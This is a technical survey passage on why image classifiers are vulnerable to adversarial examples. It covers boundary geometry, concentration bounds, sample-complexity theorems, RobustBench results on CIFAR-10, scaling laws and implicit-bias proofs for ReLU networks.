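If a classifier with a flat boundary misclassifies 1% of the copies of an image made by adding normal noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate, the boundary must be 2.33σ from the image. This is because only the noise perpendicular to the boundary can move a copy across it, and that component is normal with standard deviation σ. When σ is 0.1, the distance is 0.23 in any dimension. The full noise vector has a length of about 0.1√d, which is 5.5 for a CIFAR-10 image and 39 for a 224 × 224 colour image. The nearest error is therefore 24 times closer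 to the image than a typical noisy copy is for CIFAR-10, and 167 times closer for the larger image.

Neural networks behave in this respect much as if their boundaries were flat, although they are not. For test images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Ford and colleagues compared the noise level that produces a 1% error rate with the distance to the nearest error that an attack could find. Most results were close to the prediction for a flat boundary. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated most, with errors farther away than predicted.

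A theorem limits how far a typical noisy copy of an image can be from an error, whatever the shape of the boundary, but it does not limit the clean image's distance. If 1% of copies are errors at a noise level of 0.1, at least half of all the copies lie within 0.23 of an error, and no boundary is more robust than a flat one. The clean image can be much farther away. Suppose a classifier errs on a CIFAR-10 image only when the noise is longer than 5.71, which happens about 1% of the time. A typical noisy copy is then less than 0.2 from an error, but the clean image is 5.71 from the nearest one. In practice, Ford and colleagues found an adversarially trained MNIST network that had become more robust to small perturbations without getting better at classifying noisy digits. The closeness of clean photographs to errors is therefore a property of the networks people train, not a consequence of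 geometry alone.

Eliminating errors on noisy images is hard. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noisy images, at a noise level of 0.15. It classified 99.9% of noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

### Are real images spread out?

Shafahi and colleagues' bound is very sensitive to U. Suppose the images of a class are spread evenly over half the range of each colour value. U is then 2^d, and the bound is negative, and therefore uninformative, until the average change per colour value reaches about 0.47. In general, if U grows exponentially with d, this growth cancels the advantage the attacker gains from extra dimensions.

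Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels, and proved that this does not affect the robustness per pixel of the best possible classifier. A classifier for the large digits can average each block and pass the result to a classifier for the small ones. Averaging turns a change of length bε into one of length ε at most. Conversely, a classifier for small digits can enlarge them first, which turns a change of length ε into one of length bε. The same robustness is therefore possible at both sizes when the changes allowed to the large digits are b times as long, which is the same change per pixel. Ordinarily trained networks nevertheless became more vulnerable as the digits grew. After adversarial training, doubling the width of the image doubled the ℓ2 change needed to fool the network, in line with the theorem. Simon-Gabriel and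 colleagues saw much the same pattern in their experiment with enlarged CIFAR-10 photographs.

Shafahi and colleagues also compared MNIST digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels, which have 3,136 dimensions, with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072. The CIFAR-10 networks were far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. They attribute this to the greater complexity of photographs, whose neighbouring pixels are less strongly correlated, which should make U lower. However, they could not measure U, and digits and photographs differ in other ways. The comparison does show that the number of dimensions predicts vulnerability poorly across different kinds of image.

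The limits estimated for real datasets are mostly too loose to explain why actual networks fail, because they allow more robustness than the networks achieve. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical error region for MNIST, a half-space in the direction in which the digits vary most. It contains 1% of the digits and is an average of 6.59 away from them. An ordinary convolutional network misclassified 0.7% of digits, but its errors were an average of 1.3 away. On CIFAR-10, Fawzi and colleagues calculated that changes of 10% of an image's length as a vector could fool any classifier on at least a quarter of images. An adversarially trained network failed that often with changes of 0.2%.

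*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimated concentration directly from samples of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and in most settings found a large gap between the robustness of the best trained models and the theoretical limit. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) found a larger gap. For CIFAR-10 under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, it estimated that an attack must succeed on at least 6.3% of images, down from the earlier estimate of 18.1%, and concluded that concentration is not an important cause of existing classifiers' vulnerability. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) objects that such estimates ignore the labels. They allow errors to fall wherever they least reduce robustness, even where no sensible classifier would make them, so the achievable robustness may be lower than estimated.

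### When a robust classifier can exist

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, asked what the data must be like for a robust classifier to exist. They scale the images to fit inside a ball of radius 1. Their condition, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call localisation, is that nearly all of a class lies in a set with a volume of at most

C·exp(−dε),

where C is the volume of the region that the classifier assigns to the class. They proved that if any classifier has low error under ℓ2 changes of up to ε, at least one class must be localised in this way. Points that are safe from such changes lie at least ε inside their region, and in high dimensions almost none of a region's volume is that far from its surface. Shrinking the radius of a ball from 1 to 0.9 in 3,072 dimensions, for example, leaves less than 10⁻¹⁴⁰ of its volume.

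Localisation alone does not guarantee a robust classifier, because two classes could occupy the same small set. Pal and colleagues proved that a robust classifier exists if the classes are also separated, so that few members of one class come within 2ε of the set that holds another. The classifier assigns to each class all points in or within ε of the set that holds it. In one of their examples, half the data lie at distances spread evenly between 0 and 0.1 from a pole of a sphere, and the other half cover the rest of the sphere. The peak density of the first class is infinite, so Shafahi and colleagues' bound places no limit on robustness. A flat boundary around the pole separates the classes, and an attacker who can move a point by 0.01 can change the classification of only a tenth of the first class, however many dimensions the sphere has.

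Real photographs appear to be localised. In a June 2026 study, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues compared 192 networks on three image collections. They measured the volume of each class by fitting a box around its images, with sides along the directions in which the images vary most and least. They write this volume as exp(−λd), where d is the number of dimensions. If λ were constant, the volume would shrink exponentially as resolution rises, but λ also rose. For photographs of vegetable seeds, it averaged 0.80 across classes at 32 × 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 × 96.

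With these values, Shafahi and colleagues' bound is uninformative for any change an attacker would want to make. The attacks in the study needed a mean squared change per coordinate, γ, of roughly 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶. The bound becomes informative only when πγ is about as large as λ. For the seeds at 32 × 32 pixels, this requires changing the average colour value by half its range.

The volume measurement has weaknesses. A box in 27,648 dimensions has zero volume unless it contains more than 27,648 images, and the collections had only a few hundred to a few thousand per class. The researchers therefore added dozens of flipped, rotated, cropped and filtered copies of each image, and they do not present the results as a faithful sample of each class. The true classes may well fill more space than the boxes, but they would have to fill vastly more for the bound to imply that adversarial examples are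 unavoidable. More seriously, small boxes do not establish that the classes are separated, which is the other half of Pal and colleagues' condition, and no one has a practical way to check this for photographs.

The attacks nevertheless needed less change per pixel as resolution rose from 64 to 400 pixels a side, including when the attacker had to produce a particular wrong answer. For the seeds, these targeted attacks needed 3.8 times the mean squared change of untargeted ones at 64 pixels, and 2.25 times at 400.

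The ℓ2 length of the required change behaved differently, growing between the most robust networks at 64 and at 400 pixels by a factor of about 1.3 for identifying which AI generator made an image, 1.6 for the seeds and 2.6 for food. If the classes were spread evenly over the cube, this length would stay about the same at every resolution. If extra resolution were like copying pixels, the length needed against the best possible classifier would grow 6.25-fold over this range. Real photographs fall between these two extremes. The concentration theorems cannot account for this trend because their bounds are vacuous at these settings.

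Human vision gives another reason to doubt that photographs are spread out. A person who sorts pictures into classes is a classifier, so a theorem about every classifier applies to people. Fawzi and colleagues point out that if photographs came from a smooth generator with many independent inputs, small changes would fool people too. Pal and colleagues take the robustness of human vision as evidence that photographs are localised. Their inference is strong for changes too faint to see but weaker for visible ones, because nobody can compute the gradient of a person's visual system and search for the worst case. People can also decline to classify a picture that looks like static. Shafahi and colleagues list a "don't know" answer among the ways around their theorem, since the named classes then need not fill the cube. An attacker could still push ordinary images into the "don't know" region,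 however.

### Why training can miss it

Pal and colleagues' general proof builds a robust classifier from the sets that hold each class, but it does not show how to find those sets from examples. Ordinary training is not designed to find them either. It lowers the average loss on the training points, and many different boundaries give an equally low loss.

*When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) studies a controlled visual task with nearly unlimited training data. The network's ordinary test errors were close to the true boundary between the classes, on images that people also find difficult. Adversarial examples occurred almost everywhere, and many were obvious mistakes. Restricting the attacker to the data manifold, the thin surface on which the real images lie, removed 90% of the adversarial errors. Training with random noise, which thickens this surface,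 had a similar effect. Most of the adversarial errors were therefore where ordinary training examples never fall, and more such examples would not have corrected them.

In Gilmer and colleagues' task the errors are on the data manifold itself, and one of their networks is simple enough to show how they get there. It rotates the input, squares each coordinate zᵢ, and compares the weighted sum

α₁z₁² + … + α_dz_d²

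with 1. It makes no errors if every coefficient αᵢ lies between 1/1.3², about 0.59, and 1. On a random point the squared coordinates are all small, so the sum depends mainly on the average of the coefficients, and coefficients that are too high cancel out those that are too low. After training on one million points, most of the 500 coefficients were outside the range, yet the network classified 20 million new points without an error. An attacker can exploit a single coefficient above 1 by moving a point on the inner sphere towards that coordinate's axis, where the other terms no longer compensate.

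Gilmer and colleagues also started this network from a perfect solution. Further training kept lowering the average loss on test points but pushed coefficients out of the range, and after 1,000 steps the attack could find errors again. When they trained the network on fresh points throughout, 50 million in all, every coefficient ended up within the range. The ReLU network, trained on as many fresh points, still had errors 0.18 away, so the amount of data needed depends on the model as well as the task.

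## How many training examples robustness needs

Sample complexity is the number of training examples a learner needs to reach a given accuracy. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) compared the sample complexity of standard and robust accuracy on an artificial task simple enough to analyse mathematically. One example can be enough for high standard accuracy, but robustness to perturbations within a fixed ℓ∞ budget needs a number of examples that grows roughly as the square root of the input dimension, whatever the learning method.

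### Two noisy clusters

The task has two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. The positive class has mean θ, an unknown vector of d numbers, and the negative class has mean −θ. Each example is its class mean plus independent normal noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. θ has length √d, so its coordinates are typically about 1 in size. A natural way to learn from n examples is to flip the sign of those in the negative class, average all n, and use the average w as the weights of a linear classifier.

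Suppose d is 10,000, every coordinate of θ is +1 or −1, and σ is 5. One example has the correct sign in only 58% of its coordinates, but the score sums this slight advantage over all 10,000. If w is built from that single example, the score of a new positive input averages about 10,000, with a standard deviation of 5‖w‖₂, or about 2,550. The classifier is wrong only when the score falls at least 3.9 standard deviations below average, which happens about once in 20,000 clean inputs.

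An attacker can lower the score by ε‖w‖₁. If w equaled θ, its ℓ1 norm would be 10,000, but the noise in the single example raises it to about 40,700. At ε = 10,000/40,700, or about 0.25, the average score is zero and half of all inputs fail. Averaging 25 examples reduces the noise in each weight from 5 to 1 and ‖w‖₁ to about 11,700, so ε must reach 0.86 before half of all inputs fail.

| Examples averaged | Error on clean inputs | ε at which 1% fail | ε at which half fail |
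|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 0.004% | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 4 | below one in a trillion | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| 25 | negligible | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| 100 | negligible | 0.86 | 0.99 |

At ε = 1 the attacker can move both class averages to zero, so no classifier can do well there.

Other methods can get more robustness out of one example. A learner could keep only the roughly 500 coordinates where the example's absolute value is above 10, and give each a weight of +1 or −1. Half of the inputs would then fail at a perturbation of 0.44 instead of 0.25, although the classifier would get 2.4% of clean inputs wrong. An even better method might need no extra data, and to rule that out, Schmidt and colleagues needed a theorem that covers every method.

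They set σ in proportion to d^(1/4), roughly the most noise at which one example still gives 99% standard accuracy, and draw the coordinates of θ from a normal distribution with variance 1. If

n ≤ c·ε²√d / log d,

where c is a constant, then every learning method has an average robust error of at least ½(1 − 1/d). A classifier that always gives the same answer has a robust error of ½, so the training data are almost worthless against this attacker. In the other direction, simple averaging reaches 99% robust accuracy with a constant times ε²√d examples, provided that ε is at most ¼ and not so small that one example is enough. The two results differ only by the logarithm and the constants.

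The proof relies on the learner's uncertainty about θ after seeing the data. The learner's best estimate is m = w·n/(n + σ²), the average shrunk towards zero. Averaged over the remaining uncertainty, a new positive example is normally distributed around m and a new negative one around −m, with the same spread. The attacker subtracts m from every positive example and adds it to every negative one. Both classes then have the same distribution, centred on zero, so any classifier is wrong half the time on average. The attack is allowed if no coordinate of m exceeds ε in absolute value. The coordinates of m have a standard deviation of √(n/(n + σ²)), and the largest of d such numbers is about √(2 log d) times that. Since σ² is proportional to √d, the largest coordinate stays below ε until n reaches roughly ε²√d/log d. The attacker uses only the training data, and the same two shifts work against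 every classifier.

The theorem describes how the number of examples needed grows with d, but its guarantees are weak at ordinary sizes. For d = 10,000, σ = 5 and one example, its exact form guarantees an average error of at least 25% only when ε reaches about 0.78. For 25 examples, ε must reach 2.8, which is larger than most coordinates of θ. The growth also depends on the noise. If σ stayed at 1 as d grew, a classifier built from one example would withstand attacks up to about ε = 0.86 before failing on half its inputs. Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge that real images may have much less noise than their model assumes, and that a learner with suitable prior knowledge of θ could need less data.

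### Inputs that are nearly black and white

Their second task requires the same number of training examples as the first for standard accuracy, but a very different number for robust accuracy. Each example has d coordinates, each +1 or −1, so it is a corner of a d-dimensional cube. One corner represents the positive class and the opposite corner the negative class. Each coordinate of an example matches its class's corner with probability ½ + τ.

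If d is 10,000 and this probability is 0.6, a linear classifier built from one example misclassifies about 0.002% of clean inputs, but an attack with ε = 0.04 makes it misclassify half of them. More data helps only up to a point, because even a linear classifier built from the exact corners would still misclassify half of its inputs at ε = 0.2. Rounding each coordinate to the nearer of +1 and −1 before classifying undoes any change smaller than 1, so with this step the classifier built from one example is as accurate under attack as on clean inputs for every ε below 1.

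MNIST digits are close to this second task, since most of their pixels are nearly black or nearly white. Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of an MNIST network with a fixed thresholding layer and found that the network needed far fewer training digits to become robust. At ε = 0.1, this change alone gave nearly the best robustness then known, without adversarial training. Thresholding made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose photographs have many intermediate pixel values, so success on MNIST is poor evidence that a defence will work on photographs.

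### An exponential gap

The gap can be far larger than √d. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, constructed a task in which the first d − 1 coordinates are random signs and an arbitrary rule assigns a label to each combination of signs. The last coordinate is the label scaled down to a tiny size δ. A classifier that uses only the last coordinate is perfect on clean inputs. An attacker with a budget of δ can set that coordinate to zero, so a robust classifier has to compute the label from the signs, and it can do no better than chance on combinations missing from the training data.

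Even in 23 dimensions, 50,000 training examples, the number in CIFAR-10, are too few for any learner to become robust. The 22 signs have about 4.2 million combinations, and the training data cover at most 1.2% of them, so robust accuracy averages at most 50.6%. A classifier that applies the rule would still be perfectly robust.

Prach and Lampert found a milder version of the same problem in real photographs, using the CIFAR-10 dataset. They removed the 512 directions in which the images vary most, leaving only about 2% of the variance. A standard network trained on what remained still reached about 85% test accuracy. When they added back the 16 strongest directions, standard training gave 86% test accuracy, but robust training gave only 35% robust accuracy. The weak directions contain much of the information about the class, and a small change to an image can overwrite it.

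### Training on parts of real datasets

Experiments gave Schmidt and colleagues reason to suspect a shortage of data. Under attack, their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified essentially all training images but only 47% of test images, the best published robust accuracy at the time. Without an attack, it classified about 87% of test images correctly. On MNIST, the same procedure gave a robust accuracy of around 90%, with little difference between training and test digits.

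They then trained networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographs of house-number digits. For each subset and attack strength, they took the best result over several training budgets and, on SVHN, two network sizes. Reaching any given accuracy took many more training images under attack than without one. Standard accuracy stopped improving long before robust accuracy did on SVHN, the only one of the three datasets large enough to show where the curves level off.

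These figures come from attacks, and a stronger attack could lower them. Prach and Lampert avoided this problem by using networks whose outputs cannot change by more than the input does, measured by ℓ2 length. If the correct class's score leads every other score by more than √2·ε, no change within ε can alter the answer. On CIFAR-10, each doubling of the training set added about five percentage points to the guaranteed accuracy. They kept total computation constant by making more passes over the smaller subsets. More computation on the same images also helped, but much less. The guarantee covered only changes up to ε = 0.14, about a twelfth of the ℓ2 length of changing every colour value by 8/255.

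Network capacity did not limit robustness at this scale. One of Prach and Lampert's networks classified nearly every CIFAR-10 training image correctly with a guarantee against changes of length 1, yet did much worse on test images. Another design reached either 93.2% standard accuracy or 61.7% guaranteed robust accuracy, depending on the training loss. Prach and Lampert expect larger networks to become useful once there is far more data. A later section covers how many parameters a smooth fit needs.

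### Unlabelled and generated images

If a lack of data limits robustness, extra images should help even without labels, because a classifier trained on a few labelled examples can label the rest. In the two-cluster example, a classifier built from one labelled example would label 24 more with about a 0.1% chance of making any mistake. Averaging all 25 would then raise the ε at which half of the inputs fail from 0.25 to 0.86.

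Carmon and colleagues (2019) applied this idea to photographs in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*. They reported a robust accuracy of 62.5% on CIFAR-10, which fell to 59.53% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). Some other defences fell much further, one from 68.7% to 36.45%. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang and colleagues (2023) used 50 million training images made by a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by gradually removing noise.

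The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks such networks by accuracy under AutoAttack, and lowers a network's listed accuracy if a stronger attack succeeds. The table gives its CIFAR-10 results for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, starting with the adversarial training method Madry and colleagues published in 2018.

| Network | Images added to CIFAR-10 | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
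| Ordinary training | none | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Madry and colleagues | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best entry without added images | none | 86.10% | 58.09% |
| Carmon and colleagues | unlabelled images | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| Wang and colleagues | 50 million generated | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) | 300 million generated | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The last row is the current record. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists that network first. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives a higher figure, 75.28%, for a modified version, but RobustBench records that a stronger attack reduces this to 73.10%. None of the 98 CIFAR-10 networks that Bunzel compared in July 2026 is newer than 2024. The ten most robust average 93.65% standard accuracy, about six points below the best ordinary classifier.

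Extra data accounts for only part of the rise from 44% to 74%. The best entry without added images reached 58.09%, so nearly half of the gain came from better training methods and a larger network, using only the original 50,000 photographs. Some later entries also use much larger networks, so it is fairer to compare entries that share a design, such as the several that use WideResNet-28-10. Its robust accuracy was 59.53% with Carmon and colleagues' unlabelled images, 63.38% with 100 million generated images in a 2021 entry, and 67.31% with 20 million images from Wang and colleagues' newer generator. The newer generator's images gave higher accuracy with a fifth as many as the 2021 entry used, which suggests that quality matters as well as quantity, although the training methods may also have differed.

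Generated images help even though a generator trained only on CIFAR-10 has no information about the world beyond those photographs and its designers' assumptions. This is consistent with Schmidt and colleagues' theorem because its lower bound concerns learners that must cope with most possible values of θ. A generator that produces plausible photographs well embodies prior knowledge about photographs, which adversarial training can use. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the best robust accuracy on RobustBench is only 42.66%, even with 50 million generated images.

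### Scaling laws and a ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how far this approach can go. They adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images, and varied the quality of the images as well. A scaling law is a formula fitted to such results to predict larger runs. One of theirs gives the loss as

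A/p^α + B/n^β + E,

where p is the number of parameters, n the number of images, and the other letters are fitted constants. B and E also depend on image quality. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, but E does not. With high-quality images, the best use of extra computation is to increase p and n at about the same rate. With poor images, additional data help less.

The fits showed that Wang and colleagues had used too large a network for their computing budget. A network with 79 million parameters, less than a third as many as theirs, reached 71.59% with the same computation. Another network, trained on no real photographs, reached 71.7%.

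Even with unlimited perfect data and computation, the fitted law predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Matching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, hundreds of millions of times as many as the record network used. This estimate extrapolates far beyond any run in the study and assumes that training methods stay the same. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, had also found that extra computation improves adversarial training less than it improves standard training.

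Part of the predicted ceiling comes from the test images. Bartoldson and colleagues showed three members of their team, and the AI model GPT-4, the 2,629 attacked images that their best network got wrong. They judged that 727 of these no longer clearly showed the labelled object, and some clearly showed another one. At 32 × 32 pixels, an attack on a robust network with a budget of 8/255 can evidently change the correct answer, although the usual definition of an adversarial example assumes it cannot. If people could classify every attacked image that the network classified correctly, their accuracy on the full set would be about 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling. Leaving out the 727 images raises the network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. Three colleagues are a small sample, and the attack targeted the network rather than them, but the remaining gap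 of 17 points is too large to blame on bad test images.

### When more data hurts

More data can also make an adversarially trained model worse on clean inputs. Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, proved this for a version of the two-cluster task with a linear loss and a limit on the size of each weight. In this setting, adversarial training sets a weight to zero if the average of the training examples in that coordinate is smaller than ε in absolute value. Otherwise, it gives the weight the largest allowed size and the sign of the average.

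A coordinate with a true mean of 1 and noise of 2 is too weak to survive a training attack with a budget of 1.2. With four examples, its average often exceeds 1.2 by luck, and the probability that its weight has the right sign is 0.41 higher than the probability that it has the wrong one. With 100 examples, the average is usually close to 1, and the difference falls to 0.16. With 400, the difference is 0.02, because the average is accurate enough that the model nearly always gives the coordinate no weight.

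Whether more examples help or hurt depends on the attacker's strength, ε. When ε is small compared with the class means, every additional example helps. When ε is just below the means, performance can improve, then worsen, then improve again as examples are added. When ε is as large as the means, performance keeps getting worse after a certain point, but an attacker that strong can make the classes indistinguishable, so no classifier could be robust. The result measures performance by loss on unaltered inputs, not by robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the networks trained with the most added images have higher standard and robust accuracy than Madry and colleagues' network.

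### More data without adversarial training

All the gains on CIFAR-10 came from adding images to adversarial training. In theory, more examples may or may not improve robustness under ordinary training. Averaging more examples makes the two-cluster classifier more robust without adversarial training. But in Prach and Lampert's task, the classifier that uses the last coordinate is perfect on clean inputs, so more examples don't push ordinary training away from it.

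Experiments with small perturbations are closer to the second case. Kindermans and Staats's network, described in the previous section, had adversarial examples almost everywhere despite nearly unlimited data. ImageNet has about 25 times as many training images as CIFAR-10, but *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (2022) reports 0.0% robust accuracy for an ordinarily trained ImageNet network with 81.45% standard accuracy. An adversarially trained network of the same design had 38.14% robust accuracy and 68.46% standard accuracy. The ordinarily trained network probably lacks robustness partly because clean images provide little information about directions in which they barely vary.

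Some current vision models have trained on thousands of times more images than ImageNet contains. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, including vision-language models, which learn from pictures paired with text. They altered pictures with coloured masks, noise, blurring and changes of artistic style, and counted how often a model that had been right became wrong. The average success rate of these attacks followed

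55.5 − 3.16·log₁₀(n) per cent.

The error rate falls from about 36% for the smallest dataset to 23% for the largest, a reduction of only about a third with 18,000 times as much data. Models trained on more data also tended to be larger, so some of that improvement may be due to model size. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, still had an error rate of 10.3%. SigLIP models did nearly as well, but with about 155 times as much training data. Zimmerli and colleagues attribute part of the difference to DINOv2's more carefully selected images.

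These changes are visible, and the researchers did not adjust them to each model's weaknesses. A model that resists them may still fail under small optimised perturbations, just as training on random noise barely protected Goodfellow and colleagues' digit classifiers from a gradient attack. The 10.3% failure rate is for fixed alterations, and an attacker who could search for the worst small change to each picture might cause far more failures.

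## Directions that the training data leave undetermined

Training images vary a great deal in a few directions of input space and very little in the rest. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) reports that 98 of the 3,072 directions in CIFAR-10 account for 90% of the variance, and 216 account for 95%. For MNIST, the counts are 86 and 153 out of 784. Training fits a model's weights to these images, so it may barely affect how the model responds to changes in the remaining directions, and an attacker can change an image in any of them.

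### A linear model with data in 20 dimensions

Suppose all the training images lie in a flat k-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space, and a linear classifier with score w·x learns by gradient descent. As with the enlarged photographs, each step adds some combination of training images to w, because the loss depends on w only through their scores w·xᵢ. After any number of steps,

w = w_start + a₁x₁ + … + a_nx_n.

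The added terms all lie in the subspace. Let r be the part of w_start perpendicular to it. Training therefore leaves r at its random starting value. For any image x in the subspace, r·x = 0, so r affects neither the training loss nor the test accuracy.

Now let d be 3,072 and k be 20, and give the starting weights a variance of 1/d. The squared length of r is about (d − k)/d = 3,052/3,072, so its length is about 0.997. A step of length L directly against r changes the score to

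w·x − 0.997L.

Suppose the inputs are scaled so that a typical coordinate has size 1, which gives an image a length of √3,072, or about 55. Training has raised one image's score to 5, which logistic regression converts to a probability of 99.3%. A step of length 5.02, only 9% of the image's length, lowers the score to zero. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the attacker follows the signs of r. The absolute values of r's entries add up to about 44, so the attacker needs ε = 0.113. The standard deviation of CIFAR-10's colour values is roughly a quarter of a pixel's range. If one unit equals that quarter, ε is about 7 of the 255 brightness steps.

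A model could fit the data without being this fragile. If the two classes were at opposite points x and −x, a weight vector of length 0.09 along x would give the same scores, and an attacker would have to move the image a distance of 55 to reach the boundary.

The size of the effect depends on the share of dimensions the data leave unused. The step against r would have to be 7.1 long if the data occupied half the dimensions, and 62 long, which is longer than the image, if they occupied all but 20.

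Real images do not lie exactly in a subspace, so training does change the weights in the weak directions, but slowly. For a linear model with squared loss and learning rate η, each step multiplies the gap between the weight in a given direction and its best-fitting value by 1 − ηv, where v is the variance of the data in that direction. A direction with a thousandth of the variance therefore needs about a thousand times as many steps. Prach and Lampert found that weak directions can also contain useful information, so a network may be fragile there because it has learned to use them, rather than because training left its weights there almost unchanged.

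### Networks with a hidden layer

Melamed and colleagues extended the argument to networks with one hidden layer of h ReLU units. The units start with random weights of variance 1/d, and their outputs enter the score with random signs and a fixed weight of 1/√h. Only the first layer learns. The gradient for each unit's weights is again a sum of training images, so every unit keeps its starting weights outside the subspace. At any image in the subspace, the part of the input gradient that points out of the subspace has length at least

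√(½ · (share of units active) · (d − k)/d),

with probability at least 1 − exp(−(d − k)/16). With half the units active and data in 20 of 3,072 dimensions, this is 0.5.

A steep slope at the image does not guarantee that the answer flips farther along, because units switch on and off on the way. For narrow networks, those with 32(h − 1)log(h²d) ≤ d − k, Melamed and colleagues proved that it does flip, with high probability. A single direction works for every image in the subspace, and the step needed is at most

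8√2 · |score| · (h/b) · √(d/(d − k)),

where b is the number of active units that count towards the other class. If b/h and k/d stay fixed, this limit grows only with the score, while the length of an image grows as √d. Scores on the hardest training images stay small because the slope of the loss falls exponentially as the score rises, so training has practically stopped by the time they reach the order of (log d)².

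The theorem's constants are too loose for its limit to be useful at ordinary sizes. In 3,072 dimensions with data in 20 of them, the theorem covers networks of up to eight hidden units. If a quarter of the units are active and count towards the other class, the guaranteed step is 45 times the score. For a score of 5, that is about 227, four times the length of the image vector. The theorem helps explain how vulnerability grows with dimension, but the linear calculation better estimates its size.

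Starting with smaller weights and adding regularisation both reduce the problem. Lowering the variance of the initial weights from 1/d to about 1/d² makes the part of the gradient that points out of the subspace no longer than 1/√d, so flipping the sign of a score of ordinary size takes a step about as long as the image. As in the linear model, a regularisation penalty of ½ρ‖w‖² multiplies the unused weights by 1 − ηρ at every step.

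In practice, regularisation may be too weak to help. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) used a learning rate of 0.01 and a weight penalty of 0.0001 to train its MNIST classifier. Over the roughly 12,000 training steps, this penalty would shrink unused weights by about 1%. A learning rate of 0.1 and a penalty of 0.0005, held for 80,000 steps, would shrink them by 98%.

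Melamed and colleagues shrank the first layer's starting weights in a three-layer network, using MNIST digits reduced to their 32 strongest directions. Unrestricted attacks and attacks outside the subspace spanned by those directions then had to change the images more. Attacks confined to the subspace were almost unaffected, as the theory predicts.

### Fragile solutions where robust ones exist

Removing the leftover starting weights would not make every network robust, because gradient training can also produce fragile weights within the directions that the data determine. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) proves this for networks with one hidden layer, trained with logistic or exponential loss by gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps).

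The proof starts from an earlier result by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky, who showed that once such a network classifies every training example correctly, its weights keep growing while their direction converges. The final direction is a stationary point of the problem of finding the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. This is an example of implicit bias, the tendency of a training method to reach certain solutions among the many that fit the data.

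Small weights and robustness can conflict. Take d training inputs, where the i-th has the value √d in coordinate i and zero everywhere else, and put half of them in each class. Two networks with one hidden unit per input both give every training input a score of exactly +1 or −1:

| | Unit i computes, from coordinate zᵢ | Change that flips a training input when d = 3,072 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust network | ReLU(2zᵢ/√d − 1) | √d/2, or 27.7 |
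| Fragile network | ReLU(zᵢ/√d) | less than 2√2, or 2.8 |

In the robust network, the other units stay off until their coordinates reach √d/2, whereas in the fragile one, any increase in their coordinates switches them on. Adding 4/√d, or 0.07, to each coordinate that belongs to the opposite class switches on 1,536 units at once and changes the score from +1 to −1. The fragile network has smaller weights and no offsets, so it is the better solution by the criterion that gradient flow follows.

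The general theorem requires every training input to have length √d, and it limits their number to

n ≤ (d + 1)/(3(q + 1)),

where q is the largest inner product between two training inputs, ignoring sign. (The inner product is zero for perpendicular inputs.) If each class has a fixed share of the examples, a single direction then flips all of them with a step of order √(d/n). A network that withstands changes proportional to √d exists for the same data.

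In 3,072 dimensions, this limit on n allows only 1,024 examples if they are exactly perpendicular and about eight if they point in random directions, whereas CIFAR-10 has 50,000. The theorem also applies to larger datasets if the examples with a score of exactly 1 meet the condition. Vardi and colleagues ran experiments with up to 1,000 dimensions and d^1.5 examples, about 32,000 at most. A step far shorter than √d along a single direction still flipped every example whose score was within 10% of the lowest, a group that included at least 92% of the examples. Networks with 100 to 8,000 hidden units were about equally fragile. However, the inputs and labels were random, so these experiments concern only the training examples.

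Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extended the result to new inputs. Their data form K clusters, each belonging to one class. The cluster centres are nearly perpendicular and have length √d, and every coordinate has normal noise of standard deviation σ ≤ 1. The number of training examples must be at least K(ln d)², about 65 per cluster in 3,072 dimensions, and below an upper limit that grows faster than any power of d. The trained network then classifies almost every new input correctly. But if each class has a fixed share of the clusters, a step of order √(d/K) along a single direction changes the network's classification of almost all of these inputs, however wide the network is. There is also a network that withstands changes of length √d/8 on the same data. It responds to one cluster at a time, while the trained network is sensitive to the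 directions of all K clusters.

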